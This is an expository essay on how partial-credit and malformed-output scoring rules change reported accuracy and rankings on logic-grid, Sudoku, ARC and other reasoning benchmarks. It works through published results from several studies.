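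### ZebraLogic's results

Lin and colleagues sort their 25 puzzle sizes into four groups by the number of possible grids. The last three columns of the table give whole-solution accuracy.

| Group | Possible grids | Example | Puzzles | Cells | o1 (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under 1,000 | 3×3 | 320 | 2,520 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 84.7 |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million | 4×4 | 280 | 3,800 | 92.1 | 95.7 | 28.9 |
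| Large | 1 million to 10 billion | 4×5 | 200 | 3,880 | 78.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 |
| X-Large | over 10 billion | 6×6 | 200 | 5,800 | 42.5 | 28.5 | 1.0 |

At the 50% level, Sonnet fails in the Medium group and the other two fail in the X-Large group. Lin and colleagues call the decline a "curse of complexity". It also occurred in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, then Meta's biggest, which solved 22.5% of the Medium puzzles, 1.5% of the Large and none of the X-Large.

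Their main results give only one cell accuracy figure per model, covering all sizes, so readers can't see whether cell accuracy drops at the same point as whole-solution accuracy. A shared drop would be better evidence of a breakdown in reasoning. The overall figures are still informative when compared. The last column below applies the chance correction with c = 25%, assuming the cell scores are pooled averages.

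| Model | Whole-solution accuracy (%) | Cell accuracy (%) | Cell accuracy corrected for chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 54.3 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.9 | 28.0 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 16.3 | 41.2 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 13.7 | −15 |
| Phi-3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | −25 |

These scores come from models from 2024 and early 2025, which later models soon surpassed. *MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini reached 88% on the Large group, where o1 had 78%. The table still shows how the choice of score changes a comparison.

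Counting correct cells instead of solved puzzles reverses the order of two pairs of models. R1 solves fewer puzzles than o1 but fills in more cells correctly. Llama-3.1-70B solves 50% more puzzles than Gemma-2-27B, yet Gemma is 13 points ahead on cells. The gap between o1 and Sonnet also shrinks, from 45 points on whole solutions to 24 on cells. Part of that narrowing comes from credit for guesses, and correcting for chance widens the cell gap to about 33 points.

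*Logic.py* (Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral, 2025) reprints leaderboard scores that show an even sharper contrast. Llama-3.1-70B and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro solved almost the same share of puzzles, 24.9% and 25.2%, but Llama got 28.0% of cells right and Gemini 48.5%. Partial credit made much less difference to the paper's own system, in which a language model translates the clues into a formal language and a constraint solver finds the grid. That system scored 91.4% on whole solutions and 93.0% on cells, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

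### Cell scores that look too low

Although o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles completely, it got only 78.7% of the cells right. Phi-3.5 shows a smaller gap in the same direction, with 6.4% and 6.0%. If both scores come from the same responses, the cell score cannot be an average of per-puzzle scores. It could be pooled over all cells, because the X-Large group has a fifth of the puzzles but 36% of the cells, and most failures occur there. For o1, the two figures might instead come from different runs, since Lin and colleagues took the best of three. They ran Phi-3.5 only once, so this can't explain its scores.

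Pooling also fits the results by group. Weighted by cells, the puzzles that o1 solved completely make up about 70% of the benchmark, and those that R1 solved about 65%. The rest of each cell score has to come from partly correct grids, roughly 9 points for o1 and 15 for R1. That would mean R1 got more than 40% of the cells right in the puzzles it failed, and o1 less than 30%. R1's lead in cell accuracy thus comes entirely from partly correct grids. Either o1's wrong grids were worse, or o1 more often returned no readable grid.

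Unreadable answers are the most likely reason for the scores at the bottom of the table. Llama-3.1-8B has 13.7% of cells right and Phi-3.5 has 6.0%, both far below the 25% that random grids would get, and even below the 17% for puzzles with six houses. A model that reads the clues badly should still do about as well as guessing, but its score can fall below that if the scoring program gives every cell of an unreadable answer a zero. A guesser's score would drop from 25% to 13.7% if about 45% of the cells belonged to unreadable answers, and to 6.0% if about 76% did. The true shares may be higher, because both models did better than guessing on some of the small puzzles.

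The same thing may explain why Llama-3.1-70B solves a quarter of the puzzles but gets barely more cells right than guessing would. Lin and colleagues mention in their 2024 blog post that some models got stuck repeating the same sentences, and that one version of Gemini often failed to generate a usable response.

Both explanations, pooling and zeros for unreadable answers, are unconfirmed inferences from the published totals. The scoring script is public as part of the *ZeroEval* evaluation software (Lin, 2024), and reading it would settle both questions. A later implementation of the benchmark, EvalScope's *ZebraLogicBench*, reports the number of missing answers alongside the two accuracies, which leaves readers less to infer.

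### Comparing models on different sizes

Bruun and Smart created zebra puzzles in nine Germanic languages and used both measures to test models on the Danish and English ones. Their puzzles include red herrings, which are clues with no useful information, such as that someone knows snails are molluscs. For their main comparison, they gave two OpenAI models 100 puzzles of each size. They then used whole-solution accuracy to choose a size that was hard enough for each model, which was 2×3 for GPT-4o mini and 4×5 for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length.

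| Model and size | Whole-solution accuracy (%) | Cell accuracy (%) | Chance level for cells (%) | Cell accuracy corrected for chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 2×3 | 36 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| o3-mini, 4×5 | 42 | 66 | 25 | 55 |

With a failure threshold of 50%, both models fail at these sizes on whole solutions but pass on cells. After the correction for chance, only o3-mini passes on cells. GPT-4o mini's raw cell score was higher because its puzzle had only two houses, so random guessing gets half the cells right on average. Even whole-solution scoring is lenient for 2×3 puzzles, because a random grid solves one in eight.

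The results for o3-mini also show that errors cluster in particular puzzles. If its errors had been independent, with 66% cell accuracy, it would have solved about one puzzle in 4,000 by the q^L formula, but it solved 42 in 100. Its scores on individual puzzles had a standard deviation of about 0.4, whereas independent errors in 20 cells would give about 0.11. In the puzzles it failed, it got an average of (66 − 42)/(100 − 42), or 41%, of cells right, which is better than the 25% expected from guessing but well below the overall 66%. The overall figure therefore doesn't mean that a typical grid had a third of its cells wrong.

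Size labels do not transfer well between benchmarks either. Bruun and Smart's figures do not support their suggestion that red herrings fully explain why o3-mini did worse on their puzzles than on ZebraLogic's. Red herrings lowered whole-solution accuracy by 15 points at 4×5, give or take 7, but o3-mini's 42% was 46 points below its 88% on ZebraLogic's Large group. That group mixes five sizes, so the comparison is loose, but Bruun and Smart's additional clue types probably matter as well.

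### Answers that are right but out of place

Cell accuracy compares positions, so a model can score very low even when it gives every person the right attributes. If an answer to the nine-cell puzzle moves each person, along with their drink and hobby, one house to the right, and the last person to house 1, all nine cells are wrong. Yet Eric still drinks milk and likes photography, and the other two still have the right drinks and hobbies.

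To see whether this happened in practice, Bruun and Smart also tried every possible order of the houses in a model's answer and kept the order with the most correct cells. This made no significant difference for o3-mini at 4×5, but it raised GPT-4o mini's average cell accuracy at 2×3 from 70% to about 81%. That rise alone isn't evidence of hidden knowledge, because the more forgiving rule also raises the average score of random grids, from 50% to 75% with two houses and three attributes. GPT-4o mini's lead over chance therefore shrank from 20 points to about 6.

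A similar problem affects *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (Jahara, Dredze and Levy, 2025), which uses logic grids to look for gender bias. Each puzzle has three versions with the same logical structure. The solution fits a stereotype in one version (Alice is a nurse and Ben is a doctor) and reverses it in another, while the neutral version replaces the names with labels such as "Person A". Besides measuring whole-solution accuracy, Jahara and colleagues lined up the rows of each answer as favourably as possible and counted the swaps needed to correct every column.

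On the largest main puzzles, with four people and four categories, no model solved more than 0.6% of any version. Whole-solution accuracy could not show an effect of stereotypes at that size because it was already almost zero, but the swap count did show one. In the column with the stereotyped items, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 1.40 swaps when the solution fitted the stereotype and 1.75 when the solution reversed it. The effect was largely confined to that column, so a single score for the whole grid would have hidden it. This is a good reason to keep a partial score even when it isn't the main result.

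Jahara and colleagues also conclude, correctly, from the swap counts that models solve portions of the large puzzles, but those portions are small. Of the 24 possible orders of four values, 1 needs no swap, 6 need one, 11 need two and 6 need three, so random guessing would take 1.92 swaps on average. On the neutral puzzles, the five models needed between 1.50 and 1.70 swaps in the same column, only 11 to 22% fewer than random guessing. Llama-3.1-70B needed only 1.33 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step before answering.

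Better-than-chance scores may not come from deduction, because the chance level assumes a guesser with no prior beliefs, and language models have many. A model that ignored the clues and matched people with items by stereotype would need only one swap on average in the puzzles that fit the stereotype.

### What a near miss shows

A wrong answer with only a few wrong cells suggests that the model nearly solved the puzzle. The clearest data on such answers come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

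In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) analysed the failures of a small system that solves ARC tasks without writing out any reasoning. With two attempts per task, it solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC's first version. On the 282 tasks it failed, about 90% of its grids had the right dimensions, and the median share of wrong cells in those grids was 8.3%. On a second set of 400 tasks, generated to resemble the first, the median was 4.0%.

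These numbers need a baseline, as Sudoku scores do. If a task changes the colour of ten cells in a 12×12 grid, a system that returns the input unchanged gets only 7% of the cells wrong. Engdahl and colleagues found that 4.6% of the failed answers on the public set were copies of the input. A low cell error is strong evidence of partial success only when the task changes much of the grid.

Their controlled tests, which made one rule harder in steps, are more revealing. In one family the system had to recolour the cells inside every one of several nested frames. With five frames it still got 29 of 36 outputs right. All 36 had the right dimensions, over 99.9% of cells were correct on average, and the errors typically came from one mistaken decision about what was inside what. In another family it had to sort coloured bars by height. With eight bars it got 1 of 24 outputs right, and only 3 had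 the right dimensions. Whole-solution accuracy scores both kinds of failure as zero, and cell accuracy has no obvious value for a grid of the wrong shape.

The two families also responded differently to help. Engdahl and colleagues reran 24 of the hardest inputs in each family after adding one example of the same difficulty. Correct outputs rose from 19 to 24 for the nested frames and from none to 13 for the bars. All the near misses disappeared, but so did more than half of the complete failures, so distance from the right answer was an imperfect guide to how much the system still lacked.

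Testing a rule on several inputs gives another check. In ConceptARC, a set of 160 similar tasks, each rule has three test inputs. The system got 78% of the individual outputs right. It got all three right in 59% of the tasks, and one or two right in 52 tasks. Someone who has found the correct rule should be able to apply it to all three inputs, so Engdahl and colleagues take these partial successes as a sign that the system was not applying the rule consistently. They caution that a finished grid looks the same whether the system applied the right rule incompletely or a narrower rule in full.

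House puzzles have the same ambiguity, and the share of correct cells can overstate or understate how well a model reasoned. In the nine-cell puzzle, a model that swaps two hobbies still gets 78% of the cells right, while a model that overlooks the clue keeping the milk drinker out of house 2 gets at most a third right, no better than a random grid. Each model made one mistake, and the second may have done more valid reasoning than the first.

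Correct cells don't prove sound reasoning either. Lin and colleagues found gaps in the explanations that o1 gave with its answers, even when the solution was right. In one typical step, o1 ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for a person and concluded that he must live in house 3, without mentioning house 2. Most of o1's reasoning was hidden and may have included the missing step, but a correct grid doesn't show whether it did.

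Giving a model the same puzzle repeatedly is a more direct way to tell whether it slipped or can't solve the puzzle. Lin and colleagues let GPT-4o attempt each puzzle 128 times and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt was completely right. In the Medium group, the share solved rose from 19.6% to 92.9%. Lucky guesses can't explain this rise, because even the easiest puzzles in the group have 1,296 possible grids, and 128 random guesses would solve at most a tenth of those puzzles. GPT-4o could evidently solve most of the Medium puzzles, but not reliably. In the X-Large group, allowing 128 attempts raised the share only from 0.5% to 7.0%.

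## Other ways of giving partial credit

Suppose a model gets the nine-cell puzzle right except that it swaps the hobbies of houses 1 and 2, so that Peter cooks and Arnold gardens. Seven of the nine cells are right. Two of the three attributes (name and drink) are completely right, but only one of the three houses (Eric's) is. The grid satisfies five of the six clues. It breaks the clue that puts the cook directly to the left of the milk drinker, because the cook is now in house 1 and the milk drinker is in house 3.

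| What earns credit | Score of this answer | Average score of a random grid |
|---|---|---|
| The whole solution | 0 | 0.5% |
| Each correct cell | 7/9 (78%) | 33% |
| Each completely correct attribute | 2/3 (67%) | 17% |
| Each completely correct house | 1/3 (33%) | 4% |
| Each satisfied clue | 5/6 (83%) | 48% |

The random grids in the last column use each value exactly once. Whole-solution accuracy gives credit only for a complete, correct solution, so the only way to cheat it is a very lucky guess. Cell accuracy gives credit for every value in the right position, including guessed ones.

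Attribute credit rewards a model for settling one category completely. A model can raise this score by working on the category with the most direct clues and guessing the others. With only two houses, guessing alone gets half the attributes right on average. House credit rewards knowing everything about one person. It gives almost nothing for guessing, but a model can earn a third of the points here by working out only house 3, without using the two clues about Arnold. The clue score rewards answers that satisfy the puzzle's clues, and a model can raise it by satisfying the easiest ones.

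### Credit for satisfied clues

The clue score is the number of clues an answer satisfies divided by the number of clues in the puzzle. Like a rule checker, it needs no stored solution.

Another advantage of counting satisfied clues over counting cells is that one mistake may lose the model credit for just one clue, even if it makes most of the cells wrong. In an earlier example, a model overlooked the clue that keeps the milk drinker out of house 2 and got at most three of the nine cells right. Its grid still satisfies the other five clues, so it scores 5/6, the same as the grid with two swapped hobbies.

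But an answer can satisfy most of the clues with nothing in the right place. For example, a grid might have Eric, milk and cooking in house 1, Peter, tea and photography in house 2, and Arnold, water and gardening in house 3. All nine cells are wrong, but the grid breaks only the clue about the cook and the milk drinker, so it also scores 5/6.

ZebraLogic's puzzle generator keeps no unnecessary clues, so for each clue there is at least one wrong grid that breaks only that clue. Lin and colleagues report a median of nine clues per puzzle. A puzzle with nine clues has at least nine wrong grids that satisfy eight of the clues and score 89%.

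Two puzzles of the same size can have quite different chance levels, depending on the kinds of clue they contain. In a random grid with six houses, a clue that someone does not live in a particular house holds five times out of six, while a clue that the musician drinks tea holds one time in six.

A benchmark author also has to decide what counts as a constraint. Lin and colleagues' formal version of the example has three more constraints, one per attribute, which require every value to appear exactly once. Counting these raises the score of the grid with swapped hobbies from 5/6 to 8/9 and the average score of a random grid from 48% to 65%, because any grid that uses each value once satisfies all three.

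Translating clues into formulas can cause errors too. Lin and colleagues write the clue about the cook as a rule that if the cook lives in any house except the last, the next house has the milk. This rule doesn't apply if the cook lives in house 3, the last house, so a program that tested only the formula would count the clue as satisfied. They note that the rules must also include some unstated facts about position, such as that the last house is not to the left of any other.

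### Progress before the first error

Another approach is to count the correct entries before the first mistake. If the first error is entry t of L, the score is t − 1, or (t − 1)/L as a share. This suits puzzles solved by a sequence of moves, where an illegal move leaves the later moves without a valid position to start from. Shojaee and colleagues, for example, recorded where the first wrong move occurred in their Tower of Hanoi tests.

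The cells of a grid have no natural order, so the score depends on the order in which the program reads them. The grid with swapped hobbies scores 2/9 if the program reads it house by house, because the third cell is wrong. If the program reads it attribute by attribute, all the names and drinks come before the hobbies, and the score is 6/9.

*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose the order in which it fills in the digits. The benchmark has 100 puzzles, of which 15 are 4×4, 15 are 6×6 and 70 are 9×9. Most are Sudoku variants with extra rules, such as requiring the digits to increase along a line drawn through the grid. In the step-by-step test, the model commits to at least one digit per response and then sees the updated board. It cannot take a digit back, and the attempt ends at the first wrong one. Seely and colleagues report both the average number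 of correct digits and the share of puzzles solved. For a second test, in which the model must give the whole solution in one response, they report only the share solved.

| Model | Correct digits, 4×4 | Correct digits, 6×6 | Correct digits, 9×9 | 4×4 solved step by step (%) | 4×4 solved in one response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
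| Qwen3-235B | 6.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 46.7 |

These five models were current in early 2025. None of them solved a 6×6 or 9×9 puzzle step by step, and their partial scores at those sizes are almost as low. R1 placed about one correct digit before its first mistake, while random guessing would average 1/5 of a digit on a 6×6 grid and 1/8 on a 9×9. But one correct digit is still far from a solution, so the solve rate of zero was not the result of near misses.

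Partial credit adds surprisingly little on the 4×4 puzzles as well. Sudoku variants often start with an empty grid, and solving an empty 4×4 grid takes 16 digits. R1 solved 9 of the 15 puzzles. If all the grids had started empty, those nine solutions alone would have given it an average of 9.6 digits per puzzle, but its average was 9.5. Some grids must therefore have had starting digits, but if there were only a few such digits, R1 usually went wrong almost immediately in the puzzles it failed.

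Requiring a model to commit to its digits one at a time can also change how well it does. Qwen3-30B solved 7 of the 4×4 puzzles in one response but only 1 step by step. Seely and colleagues conclude that feedback after each step slightly improved results on the smaller puzzles, but their figures don't really support this. Of the ten models that solved any 4×4 puzzles, four did better step by step and five did worse. They ran each puzzle once, so a difference of one or two puzzles could be luck, though Qwen3-30B's difference of six is harder to explain that way.

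Puzzle size affects this score even if the model's accuracy per entry stays the same. If errors are independent and each entry is right with probability q, the expected number of correct entries before the first error is

q(1 − q^L) / (1 − q).

As the answer length L grows, the expected number of correct entries before the first error levels off at q/(1 − q), where q is the accuracy per entry. For a model with 95% accuracy, that limit is 19 entries. The expected share of the answer keeps falling, from 78% for 9 entries to 44% for 36 and 23% for 81.

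### Credit above a cut-off

A benchmark can also set a minimum level of correctness, then give full credit to answers that reach it and none to the rest. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LR^2Bench*, use a cut-off of 50%. Their 850 puzzles are of six types, including crosswords, Sudoku and logic grids, and each puzzle has many parts, such as the words of a crossword. They report three scores:

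- exact match, which is 1 if every part is correct and 0 otherwise (this is whole-solution accuracy);
- partial match, which is 1 if at least half of the parts are correct and 0 otherwise;
- subtask accuracy, which is the share of parts that are correct.

The grid with swapped hobbies would get full marks for partial match, and so would a grid with only five correct cells. The table shows averages across the six puzzle types for models from 2024 and early 2025.

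| Model | Exact match (%) | Partial match (%) | Subtask accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 23.6 | 61.7 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| o1-mini | 9.1 | 32.8 | 41.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 8.5 | 19.3 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 41.7 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.5 | 21.9 | 27.4 |

GPT-4o got 43.7% of the parts right but solved only 3.2% of the puzzles. The gap is even wider for Mistral-Large on crosswords. It got at least half of the words right in 86% of them but completed only 2%.

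The choice of score also affects the ranking. o1-mini solved almost three times as many puzzles as GPT-4o but was behind it on both partial scores. QwQ solved 17 times as many as Llama-3.1-70B but was slightly behind it on both. Missing answers explain part of this. Chen and colleagues found that QwQ gave any answer for only 65% of the parts, compared with 72% for Llama and nearly 100% for GPT-4o.

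Subtracting exact match from partial match gives the share of puzzles that a model got at least half right but did not solve. This share is about 38% for both GPT-4o and o1-preview, but o1-preview solved many more puzzles and had correspondingly fewer that were less than half right.

A cut-off can make a gradual decline look like a collapse, just as whole-solution accuracy can. If cell accuracy on a 36-cell grid falls from 60% to 40% and errors are independent, the share of grids with at least half their cells right falls from about 92% to 15%. Guessing also matters far more on small puzzles. In house puzzles, a randomly filled grid reaches the 50% mark three times out of four with two houses and two attributes, one time in five with three of each, and almost never with six of each. Part of the fall in this score as house puzzles grow would therefore come from random guesses passing less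 often.

Some partial credit does not depend on whether the answer is correct. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and other problems and check the answers, mainly for training models. In the paper's training runs, a correct answer earns a reward of 1.0 and proper formatting earns another 0.2, so a well-formatted wrong answer gets a sixth of the maximum. The reward rises sharply at the start of training, partly because the model learns the format quickly, so reading the training curves as accuracy would overstate the early progress. Stojanovski and colleagues leave the format reward out of their results tables. On a game they had kept out of training, their small model's accuracy rose only from 0% to 3.3%.

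### Credit for reasoning steps

A model that fails a puzzle may have made many correct deductions before it went wrong. Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, developed a score that credits these deductions. They tested five models on GridPuzzle, a set of 274 logic grid puzzles. GPT-4 solved the most, 14 (5.1%), but its reasoning scored an average of 0.59 out of 1.

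Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, grades the reasoning in three stages. It first extracts the conclusion of each step, leaving out any restated clues. It then breaks each conclusion into pairs that the model being graded accepted or rejected, such as "Sam – 2015" or "Sam – not 2014", and checks these pairs against the solution. Each step's score is the share of its pairs that are correct, and the score for the whole chain is the average over its steps. For example, a chain whose three steps score 1, 0.5 and 0 gets 0.5 overall.

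Average chain scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.64 across the five models and five grid sizes, and GPT-4's ranged from 0.54 to 0.62. Tyagi and colleagues see the difference between these scores and the solve rates as evidence that final answers alone don't fully capture how well a model reasons. That inference is reasonable, but the chain score also has serious problems.

The chain score gives too much credit for ruling things out. If there are four possible years, a random claim that Sam's year is not 2014 is right 75% of the time, while a random claim that it is 2015 is right 25% of the time. A model that made only random exclusions would average 0.75, more than any of the five models scored at any grid size. A chain score of 0.59 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were exclusions.

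The average also doesn't reflect where the errors occur. Tyagi and colleagues found that correct deductions came mainly in the first half of a chain and errors mainly in the second. A chain with 12 correct steps followed by 8 wrong ones scores 0.6 but ends in a wrong answer. This may be why the chain score predicts success so poorly. Gemini Pro solved far fewer puzzles than GPT-4, but its average chain score, 0.58, was almost the same. In a separate test on 60 of the smallest puzzles, GPT-4 solved 12 and had a chain score of 0.61. When prompted to make a plan first, it solved only 9, but its chain score rose to 0.62.

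The score also measures whether a conclusion is true, not whether it follows from the clues. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a right conclusion drawn from a wrong premise does not lower the score. Conversely, a model that reasons soundly by assuming something in order to disprove it could lose credit for the false assumption.

Tyagi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements with their own on a different task, sorting the errors in 20 chains into categories. The judgements matched on about 86% of the steps. This is only indirect evidence that GPT-4o calculates the chain score accurately.

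The results are now mainly of historical interest because later reasoning models solve most puzzles of this kind. Outsiders also can't grade the individual steps when a developer hides most of a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

### Credit for efficient solutions

Partial credit can also lower the score of a correct solution. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the coloured-grid tasks in ARC, consists of 135 small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, explains the original scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game has several levels, and the score for a completed level is

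min(1, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline. Ten people tried each game, and h was originally the second-lowest number of actions that anyone needed for the level. A level that the model does not complete scores zero.

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. By the same formula, a valid three-disk Tower of Hanoi solution with 14 moves instead of 7 would score 25%. ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the human baseline, mainly to limit costs, so slower solutions get no credit. Only actions in the game count. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can reason for as long as it likes without losing credit, but every exploratory move counts against it.

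Later levels carry more weight because the first ones are tutorials. Level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. In ARC Prize's example, a model that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can get at most 10/15 of the credit, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all games.

With this weighting and the squared ratio, a model can complete some levels and still get a very low total score. Suppose a model completes only the first level in 30% of five-level games, each time with twice the baseline number of actions. It has completed 6% of all levels, but its total score is 0.5%.

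ARC Prize changed the rule on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline is now the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people completed it. The maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%, but the total still cannot exceed 100%.

ARC Prize gives its reasons in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible, so comparing everyone with the second-best person partly rewarded luck. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on all but one level still could not reach 100%. With the baseline held fixed, a player who gets the maximum on the first four of five levels and 70% on the last would have scored 90% under the old cap and scores 100% under the new one. ARC Prize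 still describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the median person on every level, although a player can now fall short on one level and still score 100%.

Even a small change to the rule matters when scores are very low. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. ARC Prize estimates that the April changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI systems, which makes little difference to a person's score but is more than any launch model's entire score. Because the formula squares h/a, raising the baseline by 41% doubles the credit for a slow solution.

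Scores also depend on whether the model has a harness, which is extra software that gives it tools or instructions for playing. At launch, the official leaderboard used no harness and gave every model the same short prompt so the scores would be comparable. ARC Prize set up a separate leaderboard where developers report their own scores with specially built harnesses.

In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness made a large difference to scores on some games. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that hired researchers had built using three other public games. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

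## Scoring malformed output

All the rules so far assume that the scoring program can read the model's answer. *NPHardEval* (2023), a benchmark of 900 algorithmic questions, presents automatic checking as one of its advantages because nobody has to judge the responses by hand. But a correct solution can get no credit because of one wrong label.

### Notation errors and incomplete solutions

Malformed responses range from those with no answer to complete solutions with a small formatting error. In a reply to the nine-cell puzzle, a model might omit a closing bracket, which makes the JSON invalid, or label a field "pastime" instead of the required "hobby". It might also leave out one of the houses or all of the hobbies, or give two different grids without choosing between them.

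A benchmark author can sort these replies by whether someone who doesn't know the solution could fill in all nine cells from what the model wrote. A missing bracket or a wrong label is an error of notation, because the reader could still fill in every cell. The reply that leaves out the hobbies is an incomplete solution. It fails under whole-solution accuracy however lenient the parser is, although its names and drinks could still earn 6/9 if cells are scored separately.

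How to score a missing house is less clear. The entries for houses 1 and 2 leave only one possible name, drink and hobby for house 3. A program could fill in the row by elimination, but it would be finishing the puzzle for the model. If a reply contains conflicting grids, the program needs a rule that the author fixes in advance, such as reading only the last grid. If the program accepts a reply whenever any grid is correct, a model can raise its score by listing several guesses.

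### One set of responses, several scores

Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 60 are correct, 20 are wrong and 20 are malformed. Twelve of the malformed ones contain a correct solution. The benchmark author can score malformed responses as zero, exclude them, or repair them with a lenient parser, a program that also accepts answers in formats the prompt didn't ask for.

| Policy | Correct | Responses counted | Accuracy |
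|---|---|---|---|
| Score as zero | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Exclude | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| Repair | 72 | 100 | 72% |

With a failure threshold of 70%, the model fails under the strict policy and passes under the other two.

Excluding malformed responses gives a higher score than repairing them perfectly, because exclusion in effect counts them as correct at the same rate as the readable ones. At that rate, 15 of the 20 malformed responses would be correct, but only 12 contain a correct solution. The gap grows if models tend to produce malformed output on the puzzles they find hardest. In the extreme case, a model that gave readable answers to only the ten easiest puzzles and got all ten right would score 100%.

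The accuracy of a repaired score depends on the parser. If the parser also took a correct grid from the rough working in three of the other eight malformed responses, even though the model gave a different final answer, the score would rise to 75%.

Another option is to ask the model again. If the second request includes the model's reply and asks only for a different layout, the result should be close to the repaired score, unless the model changes its answer. Allowing a new attempt is more lenient. If each attempt has the same 60% chance of being correct and 20% chance of being malformed, one retry raises the expected score to 72%, and retrying until every response is readable raises it to 75%, the same as exclusion. This policy also favours models that fail by writing malformed output, because a readable wrong answer gets no second attempt.

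The author can also enforce the format while the model is writing, using software that blocks every token that would break the required form. If this changed nothing else, the 12 hidden solutions would count as correct, the other eight malformed responses would become readable wrong answers, and the score would again be 72%. But blocking tokens can change what the model writes next, so the solutions might not stay the same. A model that would have left out the hobbies has to fill them in, which turns an incomplete solution into a wrong one or a lucky guess. Enforcement also can't fix a response that reaches the output limit halfway through the grid.

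### How published studies treat unreadable answers

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) score malformed output as wrong. They tested models on 21 types of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each type at each level. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the puzzles at the easiest level ("trivial"), 58.1% at the third and 5.7% at the hardest. The accuracy figures don't show how many of its 17 failures on the 105 trivial puzzles were malformed replies. This matters most on easy puzzles, where a reasoning failure would be most surprising.

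*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) follows the opposite policy. It tests 53 models on simple tasks such as adding or sorting a list of numbers. The prompt asks for the final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. If the parser finds no box, it looks for phrases such as "the answer is", then for output in code blocks, and finally for a number in the last few lines.

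Srivastava and colleagues checked 500 responses by hand and report that the parser succeeded on 98.7% of them. Its more lenient methods were less reliable, extracting a wrong answer in 8.7% of cases when it searched the last lines, compared with 0.3% when it read a boxed answer. They attribute 47% of the failures to several contradictory answers, 31% to answers buried in thousands of tokens, and 22% to output such as one character repeated endlessly. These shares must come from a larger sample, because 1.3% of 500 is only six or seven responses.

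The paper says it excludes unparseable responses from accuracy because the model is at fault, not the parser. That is a better argument for scoring them as zero. A faulty parser would be a reason to leave a response out, since the model might have answered correctly. The pseudocode for the pipeline contradicts the text by counting every response in the total. With a failure rate of 1.3%, the choice changes a score by little more than one point.

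The parser's check on candidate answers creates a less obvious problem that could matter more. To avoid mistaking a number from the question for the answer, the parser rejects any candidate that fails a task-specific check. For sorting, the candidate must contain the same numbers as the question, in ascending order, so only the correct answer can pass. If the parser works as Srivastava and colleagues describe, it treats every wrongly sorted list as unreadable, and excluding those lists would give a score of 100% to any model that sorted even one list correctly. A parser can safely check that an answer is a list of numbers, but it must not use the solution to decide what the model's answer was.

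### Unequal failures between models

Malformed output also affects comparisons between models, because weaker models tend to produce more of it. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) studied how to send each question to the cheapest model that can answer it. The study gave about 20,000 multiple-choice questions, half on general knowledge and half on medicine, to four sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Its parser found no answer letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's general-knowledge responses and 5.4% of the largest model's. On the medical questions, the rates were 5.2% and 0.6%.

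Garg and Sagtani exclude unreadable responses. On the general-knowledge questions, the smallest model then scores 53.2% and the largest 82.1%, a gap of 28.9 points. Scoring the unreadable responses as zero would lower their accuracies to 46.6% and 77.7% and widen the gap to 31.1 points. The smallest model loses more because more of its output is unreadable. Nobody knows how many of the missing answer letters would have been right.

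Garg and Sagtani present these rates as format mismatches, but they also say that most of the general-knowledge failures were responses cut off by the 256-token limit. The rates therefore don't show how well each model follows a format.

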